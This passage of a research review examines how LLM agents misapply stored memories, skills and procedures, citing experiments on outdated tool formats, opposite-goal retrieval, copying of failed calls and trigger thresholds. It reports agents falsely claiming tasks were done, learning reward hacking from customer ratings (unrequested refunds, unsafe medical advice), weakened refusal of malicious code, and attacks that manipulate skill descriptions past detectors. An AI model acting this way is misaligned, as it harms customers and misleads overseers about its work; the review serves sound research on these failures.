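An earlier pilot also produced an unexplained error. When asked for four units of almonds and three of rice crackers, the model gave the correct total of $20.00 without a procedure, but $36.80 with either of two stored procedures, because it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20. Both procedures call for the lowest price, so following them would not produce this error. Eighteen follow-up runs showed no repeatable pattern. The error appeared only with memory, but that isn't enough to show that memory caused it.

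### Silent changes to a tool

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found large losses after much smaller changes. They built simple online services, including a calendar and a task list, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar takes the list of invitees in a field named "attendees", and the other takes it in "guests". The highest priority is 1 in one version of the task list and 4 in the other.

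Some agents completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. For comparison, other agents did only the second task. All agents could look up the current documentation with a single search.

The services accept outdated requests without an error message. If an agent sends "attendees" to the version that expects "guests", the calendar ignores the field, saves an event with nobody invited and returns its usual confirmation. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production endpoints also ignored a field they did not recognise. In the online shop, a similar failure would occur if the payment service started reading amounts in cents instead of dollars. The stored procedure "issue a refund" would still match the customer's request, but it would send 20 cents for a 20-dollar refund.

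The table gives the average success of six models on the second task.

| Where the agent could find the current usage | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool's definition, which the agent always sees | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only in the documentation (a field or value) | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Only in the documentation (the meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% |
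| In neither (the meaning of a number) | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience helped most when the documentation left out the answer, because agents without experience had to guess. After a change, though, outdated experience was worse than no experience in every row of the table.

When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience always looked them up before first trying to save anything, but experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was current. One model noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field called duration_minutes but wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes a similar shortcut. In one task, an agent with past experience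 in its context submitted an answer immediately in every attempt, while versions without that experience always ran a query first.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the form of storage mattered. They had the second request refer back to the earlier task, for instance by asking the agent to invite "my review panel", so that the agent would need the earlier task. Agents without the earlier task succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time.

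| Where the agent kept its experience | Success, current experience | Success, outdated experience | First attempt used the old format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| A note that the agent always sees | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| Retrieved entries from the note | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| A skill (a script and a note) | 91% | 61% | 71% |

Scores fell by 20 to 53 points with every form of storage. Outdated experience was still much better than none here, because the agents needed facts from the earlier task. Their first attempts named the right people or other details at least 95% of the time and went wrong only in the format. A stored procedure can therefore be only partly out of date, and an agent that ignored it entirely would lose the part that is still correct.

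Agents with a skill used the old format almost twice as often as agents with only a note. This fits the idea that a script is harder to reconsider than text, although the experiment did not test agents with a script but no note.

The error became more common the more often agents had used the old procedure. After a change, they succeeded in 46% of runs with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Agents whose experience was current still succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, so longer conversations did not make agents worse at the tasks in general. Because the error depended on the number of past uses, it resembles a human capture slip more closely than a wrong choice from a skill library does. Like the people who practised Luchins's water-jar rule, the agents needed only a few successes before they began making the error. Xu and colleagues note the similar behaviour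 but don't claim a shared mechanism.

Qwen3.8-Flash was an exception. After every request, it read back what the service had saved, and it nearly always corrected its mistakes. Another exception was a mail service's change to who receives a reply by default, which hurt no model's performance because the agents specified the recipients anyway. A procedure that states such a choice explicitly keeps working when the default changes.

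The services were artificial, and each change affected only one detail. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested whether agents could update skills for real software projects, using 105 releases that each left some skills outdated. The best of six agents scored 69.7%, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for the physical world.

### Opposite goals and mirrored controls

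An outdated procedure can have the right goal and the wrong details, but an agent may also retrieve a procedure with the opposite goal to its task. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. An agent without memory solved a group of tasks that required finding a living thing, but Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. According to the paper, Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar but opposite goal and followed it exactly, ending in a state that the test penalises.

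Hermes and the memoryless agent are different programs, so they differ in more than memory. Hermes also scored about half as much as the memoryless agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps where opposite goals seem to matter little. Some of Hermes's losses therefore probably have another cause.

STRATA, a memory system by Zhu, Li and colleagues, marks pairs of procedures with opposite operations, such as heating and cooling. Instructions for melting tin and for freezing it share much of their wording, so a search may return the wrong one. When STRATA retrieves either procedure in a pair, it adds the other with a warning not to confuse the two.

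Zhu, Li and colleagues tested STRATA with and without these links, a fairer comparison than the one with Hermes. On ScienceWorld, the average score was 78.7 without links, 89.8 with links placed by hand and 96.7 when a rule added a link for every listed pair of opposites. A memoryless agent with the same model scored 80.6, so memory without the links brought no benefit. On WebArena, a set of website tasks with few opposite operations, the links raised the score by only 1.8 points.

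The ScienceWorld test had just 23 tasks, and its scores vary a lot between runs. The rule also depends on a list of opposites that the researchers supplied, which contains only two pairs: heating and cooling, and creating and deleting. Neither pair describes a search for a living thing, so the rule would probably not have prevented the failure in Hermes.

Two requests can also call for opposite corrections without containing opposite verbs. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18 that wrongly leaves out those who are exactly 18. An agent can save the correction, which replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", but the same change would spoil a query for people strictly above 18. On requests designed to resemble an old one in this way, the rate of harmful memory use was 11.8% when each record included a condition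 for its use and 34.2% without those conditions.

A reversal can also occur in the middle of a task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied an agent that played games without instructions and kept what it learned in scripts and notes. In one game, the action that brought two markers together on level 4 did the opposite on level 5, and its effect reversed again on level 6. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5.

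One run corrected the error by changing the saved direction, but the new direction was wrong on level 6. The other two rewrote the script to require the direction as an input each time. On level 6, they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. This fix worked better because the script no longer assumed a direction.

The agent rarely reused an old script on a new level, doing so in only 33 of 630 uses of an earlier script across seven runs with three models. Outdated values survived mainly because the agent typed them again into new scripts and notes, so deleting the old scripts would not have been enough to remove them. Wu and colleagues had no comparison without memory, so they can't say how much these errors hurt performance. In the run where the agent got the direction wrong twice, it still completed all 183 levels, presumably because it could see the effect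 of a wrong move and try again.

### Old actions copied from the record

A few outdated lines can spoil a long record of successes. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For each task, the agent received ten records of successful runs from a version of ALFWorld that used a different format for some actions.

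| Memory | Success, Qwen2.5-14B | Success, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records, old format | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| The same records, cut to about an eighth of their length | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records, with old actions rewritten | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Only 19 of 877 lines needed rewriting, which barely changed the length, so the outdated actions must account for most of the damage. Shortening the records helped the larger model more than the smaller one, but it also removed some of the outdated actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

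Both Qwen models are old, but the success rate of the more recent GPT-5.4-mini also fell with the outdated records, from 78.4% to 59.7%. Records collected in the current format did not cause a drop, and they raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9%.

Coding agents can also copy too much from a different kind of task. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories from other benchmarks and examined problems that agents had solved only without them. They identify three main causes of failure: a memory that looked similar but had a different structure gave the agent wrong assumptions, advice about testing led it to trust superficial checks, or it applied a good practice that conflicted with the task. In one case, an agent applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ program. The third cause is close to what Reason calls misapplying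 a good rule. Kim, Kang and colleagues don't report how common each cause was, and on average the memories helped.

Agents may repeat an action simply because its text is in their context. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* with calls that had just failed, using six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen the call and its error message.

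To find out why, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The change in the log-probability of the failed call then splits into two parts:

total change = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the total increase was 13.91, with 11.67 from the presence of the call and 2.24 from the error message. If the model had used the error message well, the message's effect would have been negative and large enough to cancel the call's. Across the six models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second test with faulty programs, the error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but far too little to outweigh copying.

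Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repetition more common, because it returned the models to the situation that had produced the mistake.

Gumaan's experiment used failed calls rather than stored procedures, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. None of the models tested was close in size to those that run most agents, so the strength of the effect in those models is unknown. The experiment does show that copying can outweigh clear evidence of failure. Copying would also explain why the larger models in Xu and colleagues' tests kept using old field names with the new ones in view, although that study did not establish the cause.

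### What separates harm from no harm

Cao suggests that the mismatched procedures may have done no harm because the current evidence was explicit. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by changing what agents with outdated experience saw before the second task.

| Added before the second task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
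| A notice that the service had changed | 50% | Not tested |
| Current documentation, in the standing instructions | 54% | Not tested |
| Current documentation, next to the request | 99% | Not tested |
| "Read the documentation first", in the standing instructions | 29% | Not tested |
| "Read the documentation first", next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

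The position of the evidence in the context mattered more than its presence. Documentation placed next to the request raised success to 99%, but the same documentation had little effect in the standing instructions. A standing instruction to read the documentation made results worse, because agents followed it on the first task but almost never on the second.

This may explain why Cao found no harm. All the prices and discount rules were in the request itself, where current evidence worked best for Xu and colleagues. Moving the discount rule to the standing instructions would be an easy way to test this explanation, but nobody has done so. The studies also differ in how the memory arose. Cao supplied a written procedure, while most of the agents in *Experience Rot* had just used the old format themselves.

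Experiments have also varied whether the agent sees its error afterwards. Instructing the agent to read back the saved result worked even when the documentation lacked the answer, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. When the service returned the saved event or task automatically, success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong result and did not correct it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which changes one hidden assumption behind a previously successful strategy, similarly found that whether agents observed the change did not by itself explain whether they recovered.

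The evidence on how concrete a procedure should be is more mixed. Kim, Kang and colleagues compared full records of past commands with general lessons drawn from them. GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of problems without memory, 53.4% with the full records and 56.0% with the lessons. The records lowered its score on two of the six benchmarks, although one of those losses probably amounted to a single task. They also tested concreteness more directly by dividing the lessons according to how much they revealed about the original task. The more general lessons did better by only 1.1 points.

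The results of Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that concrete detail is harmful mainly when it is wrong. Full records of every action were among the most useful memories once the format was current. A general lesson such as "check the required format first" is less likely to go out of date, but it also saves the agent less work.

None of these experiments varied the length of the current task while keeping everything else the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the records, and Xu and colleagues varied the number of earlier tasks. Harm doesn't require a long task, since the agents in *Experience Rot* failed on tasks that needed only about three model calls. A longer task might make the error worse by giving it more steps to affect, or it might give the agent more chances to notice the error. Similarly, *When the World Is the Test Suite* found no study of physical robots that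 made a controlled change to the camera, the robot or its basic commands and reported how much of a stored code library still worked.

Agents that copy a stored procedure too faithfully can also copy a step that can expose its errors. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, which ended by checking the saved result, 84% of agents copied the check. Their success rate with outdated experience was 88%, compared with 46% after their own earlier task and 58% after the written task without the check.

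## Unsafe actions in simulated service and reports from deployed agents

Besides following outdated procedures, an agent can learn a routine that was never right, for instance if its memory records how customers rated each action but not whether the action was appropriate. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated sales, customer service, medicine and finance in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. One of their cases closely resembles the refund example.

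### How ratings led to refunds

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten for each role. In each case, the agent saw six records of earlier interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and the past success rate of every available action. It then answered a new request. The prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

In the published service case, refunds had a 99.5% success rate and policy explanations had a 2% success rate. One record described a customer who asked about the return policy and got a refund. The customer scored the interaction 99 and wrote, "I... didn't even ask for a refund, but okay, thanks!" When a new customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded that customer's latest order. In a medical case, the records favoured reassurance over sending people to hospital, and the same model told someone with a gunshot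 wound to the chest to rest and breathe deeply.

The table gives the number of unsafe responses in one run, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
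| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Shao and colleagues report an average unsafe rate of 71.8% across all the models, which are now old, compared with 0% when the agents had no memory. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on at most two of each model's 40 responses.

The agents without memory had the same definition of success, so that definition alone did not lead to refunds. However, the judge was asked whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If it was asked the same question about agents without memory, they could hardly fail, and their zero failure rate is weaker evidence. The experiment also did not test a balanced memory, in which explaining a policy sometimes earned a good score. Its rates therefore measure how models respond to very lopsided records, not how often an agent would collect such records at work.

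To test whether an agent could collect them by itself, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. In each round, a simulated customer, instructed not to request a refund outright, described a problem or asked about a policy. The agent chose an action and replied. A simulated evaluator scored the reply, and the agent's memory stored the score and a written comment.

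Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its unsafe rate suddenly rose. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The timing makes this refund a likely cause, but the agent stored other records in those ten rounds. Replaying the rounds without the refund would be a better test.

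The feedback was also artificial. One published rating prompt has a simulated customer give a high score only if the salesperson lies about what a drone can do. Real customers sometimes reward bad service too, but the simulation can't show how often.

### Spurious activation or a bad goal?

Refunding a customer who only asked about exchanges is a spurious activation if judged by its outcome, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated reason suggests that it had not confused the two kinds of request. It described the earlier refund as a response to "a policy question" and wrote that it had to choose whatever was most likely to produce a successful interaction. A more precise description of when to issue a refund might therefore not have prevented the refund.

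Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut that earned high scores in the past but works against the user or the company. They also describe it as a drift in the agent's goal, which is somewhat misleading for the 40 written cases because the prompt told the agent from the start to aim for high scores. The agent learned from its memory that unrequested refunds could earn them.

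In the published service case, refunds were both the most common action in the records and the best rated, so either fact could explain why the agent issued them. An experiment would distinguish these explanations better than the model's stated reasons. As in devaluation studies of habits, the same refunds could be kept in memory but given low ratings. An agent that chooses actions by their ratings should then stop issuing refunds, while one that repeats its most common action should continue.

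A question unrelated to refunds, such as one about opening hours, would also help distinguish a misleading cue from a bad goal. The agent should answer it normally if the word "refund" or a similar cue causes the error, but may refund that customer too if it is pursuing high scores. In the 100-round simulation, the agent came to prefer refunds whatever the request, which fits a bad goal better than a misleading cue. But the requests didn't vary much, since all the customers had a complaint or a policy question.

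A third test would add a new action with a better record than refunds, such as sending a gift voucher. An agent pursuing high scores should switch to vouchers. The two causes can occur together, since an agent might first issue refunds to raise its scores and later repeat them because they fill its memory. If the cause is a misleading cue, a better trigger could correct it, but if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, the shop has to change what it counts as success.

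Some agents overrode their records when the stakes were high. Claude Sonnet 4 told another person with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, reasoning that the low scores for hospital visits came from people without a real emergency. In Reason's terms, it noticed a countersign. Shao and colleagues suggest that dangerous or illegal requests trigger a model's safety training more strongly than routine service questions do. This may be why finance had the fewest unsafe responses. One finance user asked when to steal money from a grandmother's retirement account, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than an unnecessary refund.

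### The 2026 follow-up

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. They also tried a prompt meant to reduce the influence of memory. The table gives the average unsafe rate for each role.

| Role | No memory | With memory | With memory and the protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
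| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Ten of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave unsafe responses in 90% to 100% of service cases once they had the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any role, so even very one-sided records don't lead every model to respond unsafely. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, failed all ten service cases in the earlier study.

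Memory explains less of the problem in sales, where the models were already unsafe in about half the cases without it. This also conflicts with the first study, which found no unsafe responses without memory. The difference could come from the choice of models or from a change in how the judge assessed them. Each model had ten cases per role, so a change of 10 or 20 percentage points for one model is only one or two cases.

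In the first study, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, which reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the follow-up, a protective prompt reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service. Two other models each had two more unsafe cases in sales with the prompt than without it. If the agents were pursuing high scores, such warnings could fail because they don't change what counts as success.

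### Saved tools in a new setting

In the refund cases, memory consisted of examples and ratings. Shao and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a program for one task, saved it and could reuse it in the next, which is closer to activating a stored procedure.

In one example, the agent first had to make the configuration files in a test system identical to those in a development system, so it wrote and saved a tool called sync_directories. It then planned to use the same tool for its next task, updating a single database file in the live system. Shao and colleagues concluded that this would have deleted every other configuration file in the live folder. Both tasks involve copying configuration files, but the tool is suitable only if the two folders should match.

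In another example, an agent saved a tool that finds personal details in customer data by looking for columns such as name and phone number. It then reused the tool to anonymise medical records, but left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify a patient. The user had encouraged the reuse by urging the agent to save time with existing capabilities.

These are two of five cases that the researchers wrote to illustrate the risk, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. A larger test with 25 pairs of tasks measured a broader problem. On average, eight models handled the second task in a pair unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these failures the saved tool had a security flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Many of these errors are not spurious activations, because a tool for unpacking archives, for example, still applies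 when the archive is malicious. The follow-up found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Memory can also interfere with unrelated decisions. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code, but only 54.4% when its prompt included strategies it had drawn from ordinary software tasks. Some of the drop may come from the wording of that prompt, which also encouraged the agent to use the strategies to complete the current task. The original prompt only called it a helpful coding assistant.

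### Reports from deployed agents

Field reports describe real rather than simulated use. But like the diaries of human slips, they can't provide error rates, and they overrepresent problems that people notice.

Many first-hand reports describe skills that failed to activate, often because a program had shortened the list of skills that the model sees. *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), a developer's blog post, found that Claude Code limited this list to 15,000 characters by default and left out any skills past the limit without warning. Claude also had standing instructions never to use a skill that wasn't on the list.

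Crosley's *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* describes a related failure in which five of 84 installed skills reached the model as names without descriptions. The missing descriptions were not unusually long, and their files resembled the others in size and format. After Crosley shortened 74 descriptions, reducing the total from 21,848 to 9,885 characters, all five missing descriptions reappeared in the same session. This is good evidence that the total length caused the loss. It is weaker evidence for Crosley's conclusion that the agent could not choose those skills, since a model might still open a skill named "swiftui" for a job that involves SwiftUI. Crosley did not count how often the agent missed them.

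Other coding agents have similar limits. In *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a report on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user found that the program cut each description to 80 characters, which removed the advice on when to use the skill. Vaughan (2026), in *The 2% Ceiling*, writes that Codex has a limit of 2% of the model's context window and that users can't change this limit. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* gives a limit of 1,536 characters for each skill in Claude Code's list and advises writers to put the main use first.

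A length limit could also cause spurious activation by cutting off a warning. Suppose the shop's description reads, "Handles customer refunds for all orders, including sale items and gift purchases. Do not use for policy questions." With a limit of 80 characters, the model would receive the broad first sentence but not the exception. None of the reports describes such a case, though their writers might not have connected an unwanted activation with a missing sentence.

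There is less evidence of skills that start too often. Until version 2.1.215 of Claude Code, released in July 2026, the model could start the built-in skills /verify and /code-review on its own, but now only a user can. Anthropic says this lets users decide when to use time and tokens on these long checks. Crosley reports that /deep-research stopped starting by itself two versions later. These changes suggest that the skills ran when users didn't want them, but Anthropic gives no figures. Some unwanted code reviews are also of work that does need reviewing, so the procedure applies but is a poor use of time.

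Some skill writers also set very broad triggers. One of Crosley's descriptions told the agent to use a craftsmanship skill for "any non-trivial changes" to several kinds of software. Crosley cut the description from 686 characters to 126 and says it still works the same way, but doesn't report a test. Eleven of the original descriptions contained commands such as "ALWAYS" or "NEVER". Crosley argues that a model may obey these commands without opening the skill, and cites a study of about 6,000 runs in which descriptions changed agents' behaviour in this way.

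Anthropic's documentation also acknowledges that the launch steps /verify saves can mislead later runs. Claude edits these steps only after they have misled a run, for example through a command that failed. This is a sensible way to correct visible errors, but it wouldn't correct a command that runs successfully in the wrong setting.

An agent may also run the wrong skill when a project contains several with the same name. In Claude Code, if a project has one "deploy" skill for the whole project and another for its website, typing /deploy runs the general one. Since version 2.1.203, Claude Code has also instructed the model to use the website's version when working on the website's files. The documentation describes this safeguard but no incident that led to it.

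### Why incidents are hard to count

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives a more systematic record of one deployed system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu and an AI collaborator investigated 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong but the automatic checks reported no problem.

The study sorted the incidents into five classes: quirks of the operating environment, wrong design assumptions, errors that the software hid, false reports written by a language model, and omissions in running the system. No class is specifically for procedures that ran in the wrong situation. This doesn't show that the error is rare, because many of the jobs ran on a schedule, which gave the agent fewer chances to choose a wrong one. The study also covers only failures that someone eventually found and investigated.

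One incident comes close to being a spurious activation. The system saved an error page instead of the data for a routine digest, and the language model turned it into a false story about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The digest was due, so the system had started the right procedure but given it bad input. If this counted as a spurious activation, so would almost any failure in a scheduled job.

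Wu's results suggest why spurious activations may go unreported. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output, while 4,286 software tests caught almost none. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed. A mistaken refund could go unnoticed just as long, since the customer has little reason to complain.

Public incident records are more useful for studying attacks than for studying spurious activation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven incidents, all of which concern security rather than accidental errors in choosing a skill. It is hard to find a well-documented case of a deployed agent running a stored routine in the wrong setting. Many reports of agents deleting files or sending unwanted messages don't establish whether a stored procedure was involved, so counting them would not make the record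 more informative.

### Manipulated descriptions

Someone who publishes a skill can also deliberately influence how often agents choose it. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* with 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They gave an agent two versions of each skill that did the same job but had different descriptions. Across four models and 8,000 trials, the agent chose the version with the altered description 77.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the wording made no difference.

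Either version could do the job, so this is not a rate of spurious activation. The altered descriptions were also longer, and comparing them with descriptions lengthened by harmless text would show how much length mattered. Still, the result suggests that an honest writer could cause errors by overselling a skill. If the shop described "issue a refund" in more impressive terms than "answer a question about refunds", the agent might choose it more often for both kinds of message.

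Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, found a larger change when an attacker controlled both the skill's description and a ready-made prompt that the user had copied. Across eight models, the rate of choosing the attacker's skill rose from 15.2% to 63.5%. The attack works only if the user has installed that skill and uses the attacker's prompt for a suitable task. The experiment did not measure how often anyone attempts this attack.

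Existing defences offered limited protection. Agents still chose the attacker's skill 47.8% of the time with one program designed to detect malicious instructions and 46.9% with another. The programs also wrongly blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of normal inputs, respectively, which would make them impractical for many services. Human reviewers blocked the manipulated material in 2.9% of their judgments, compared with 91.4% for material that openly told the agent which skill to choose.

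Saha and colleagues recommend that registries review whole skill files and explain why they ranked or approved a skill. They also recommend that agents choose skills based on evidence of what each can do and give each skill only the permissions it needs. They did not measure how well these defences work. Permissions for a refund skill would have to limit when it may send money and how much.

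## Tests of trigger design

A trigger that makes the correct decision on almost every request can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose that 1 request in 100 needs a certain procedure, and its trigger fires on 95% of those requests and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, the trigger fires on 95 of the 100 that need the procedure and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. It makes the correct decision on about 98% of requests, but only 95 of its 293 activations, about 32%, are correct.

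Catching more of the right requests would hardly raise the share of correct activations. Even if the trigger caught all 100, only 34% of activations would be correct. To reach 90%, a developer would have to cut the false firing rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The problem arises because the procedure is rarely needed. In the online shop, 900 of 1,000 messages about refunds ask for one. A trigger with the same two rates would start "issue a refund" correctly 855 times and wrongly twice. If the shop used an equally accurate trigger for double charges, which only 1 message in 100 reported, about two out of three activations would be wrong.

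### How sure an agent should be

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the procedure fits the request, C_F the cost of a spurious activation and C_M the cost of a missed one. Activating has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and not activating has an expected cost of pC_M. Activating is cheaper when (1 − p)C_F < pC_M, which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

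The threshold is 0.5 if a spurious activation and a missed one are equally harmful, and 0.99 if the spurious activation is 99 times as harmful.

In the shop, a mistaken refund takes 20 minutes to reverse and a missed activation loses 30 seconds. The ratio is 40 to 1, so the agent should issue a refund automatically only if the chance that the message is a refund request is at least 40/41, or 97.6%. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 policy questions and 45 of the 900 refund requests were phrased as general questions. A message phrased that way has a 36% chance of being a refund request, far below the threshold. The other messages are 855 refund requests and 20 policy questions, so each has a 97.7% chance of being a refund request, just above the threshold. If a mistaken refund lost 99 times as much time as a missed activation, the threshold would be 99%, and the agent should not issue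 a refund automatically for either kind of message.

The consequences of an error also differ from step to step. *Signals and Queries* (2026) points out that showing a model one unneeded skill description uses a few dozen tokens, while a skill whose description never reaches the model cannot be used at all. A step that only narrows the list of skills, such as the search before each task in *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), should therefore have a low threshold, and the step that sends money should have a high one.

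Loading an unsuitable text skill often does little harm too. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, gave a model 199 problems in mathematics, logic and medical calculation, each with the wrong skill that a keyword search ranked highest. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 81.4% without a skill, a difference that chance could explain. The wrong skill spoiled 12 answers, but only six of these showed the harm again in reruns. It corrected six other answers, and in 169 cases it only added computation. The test doesn't measure the harm a wrong skill could do when an agent takes actions, such as transferring money.

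### Testing descriptions on labelled requests

A developer can test a description on requests that should and should not activate the skill, then rewrite it. Agent Skills recommends using about 60% of the requests to find errors and holding back the rest to choose the best version. Without held-out requests, a developer can fix each failure by adding keywords from the failed request and end up with a description that works only on the test requests.

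A test of the suggested size can reveal a bad description but is too small to confirm that a description is good. If four of ten negative requests are held out and each is run three times, the skill has 12 chances to fire wrongly. If it never does, its true rate could still be as high as 22%, even treating the repeated runs as independent. Confirming a rate below 2% takes about 150 different negative requests without an error. Agent Skills also suggests passing a negative request if the skill fires in fewer than half of its runs. A skill that fires on a request 30% of the time would pass a three-run test 78% of the time, so this threshold is too lenient for a skill that deletes files.

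Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, automated the rewriting of skill descriptions for a Microsoft group-chat agent with nine skills, including email, calendar and people search. A language model wrote a description, then revised it based on the requests that had wrongly activated the skill or failed to activate it when they should have. On 372 test requests, the agent's average F1 score was 79.2% with these descriptions and 79.4% with descriptions that staff had tuned by hand. The automatic method took 3.8 minutes per skill, while one employee took 120 minutes to tune one skill by hand.

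The time saved is clearer than the effect on errors. Descriptions written without error feedback already scored 78.4%, and repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points. Each test also replaced only one of the nine descriptions, which limited how much the score could change. Rewriting helped more when the agent had to search ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools. A single rewrite raised F1 there by about 4.5 points, but the original descriptions were placeholders and easy to improve. The gain was less than one point when the agent had a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools.

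Showing the model only spurious activations or only missed ones produced almost the same gain, and F1 doesn't reveal which of the two became rarer.

If two skills both reasonably fit a request, no wording of their descriptions can assign it correctly. Zhou and colleagues blame such overlap for the poor results of two skills, one of which retrieved internal knowledge and shared some of its work with people search. Their figures only partly support this explanation, since the agent scored 81.0% with the rewritten description of that skill and 79.4% with the hand-tuned one. Even so, if "issue a refund" also included explaining the policy, the shop would have to divide the work between its skills differently before a better description could help.

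Some automatic checks mainly detect missed activation. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens descriptions, runs real requests through Claude Code and restores deleted text if the skill no longer starts. *ReSkill* (2026) rejects many new triggers if they fire on less than half of a stored sample of cases. The rule ensures that a skill is used often enough to evaluate it during training, but it would be a bad rule for a shop's rare procedures. If 1 request in 100 needs a procedure and its trigger fires on half of all requests, at least 98% of activations are wrong.

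### Exclusions and countersigns

A description can also include conditions for not using a procedure, for example "Do not use if the customer is only asking about the policy." In Reason's terms, such a condition is a countersign. Written exclusions have had mixed results with agents.

In *SkillSeam*, adding "not for" labels to a library of 16 skills lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 85.7%, but this could be chance because each test group had only about 100 runs. Making the main condition vague had a much clearer effect. When bland labels replaced specific yes-or-no conditions, conflicts between skills rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30 of 32, and agents loaded 3.7 times as much skill text, though accuracy fell by only about 3 points. For the shop, "Has the customer asked for money back?" is a better condition than "handles refund matters" because the agent can check it against the message.

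Conditions of use did help in Pu and colleagues' tests of saved database corrections, where a stated condition gave exactly the information that distinguished a new request from a similar old one.

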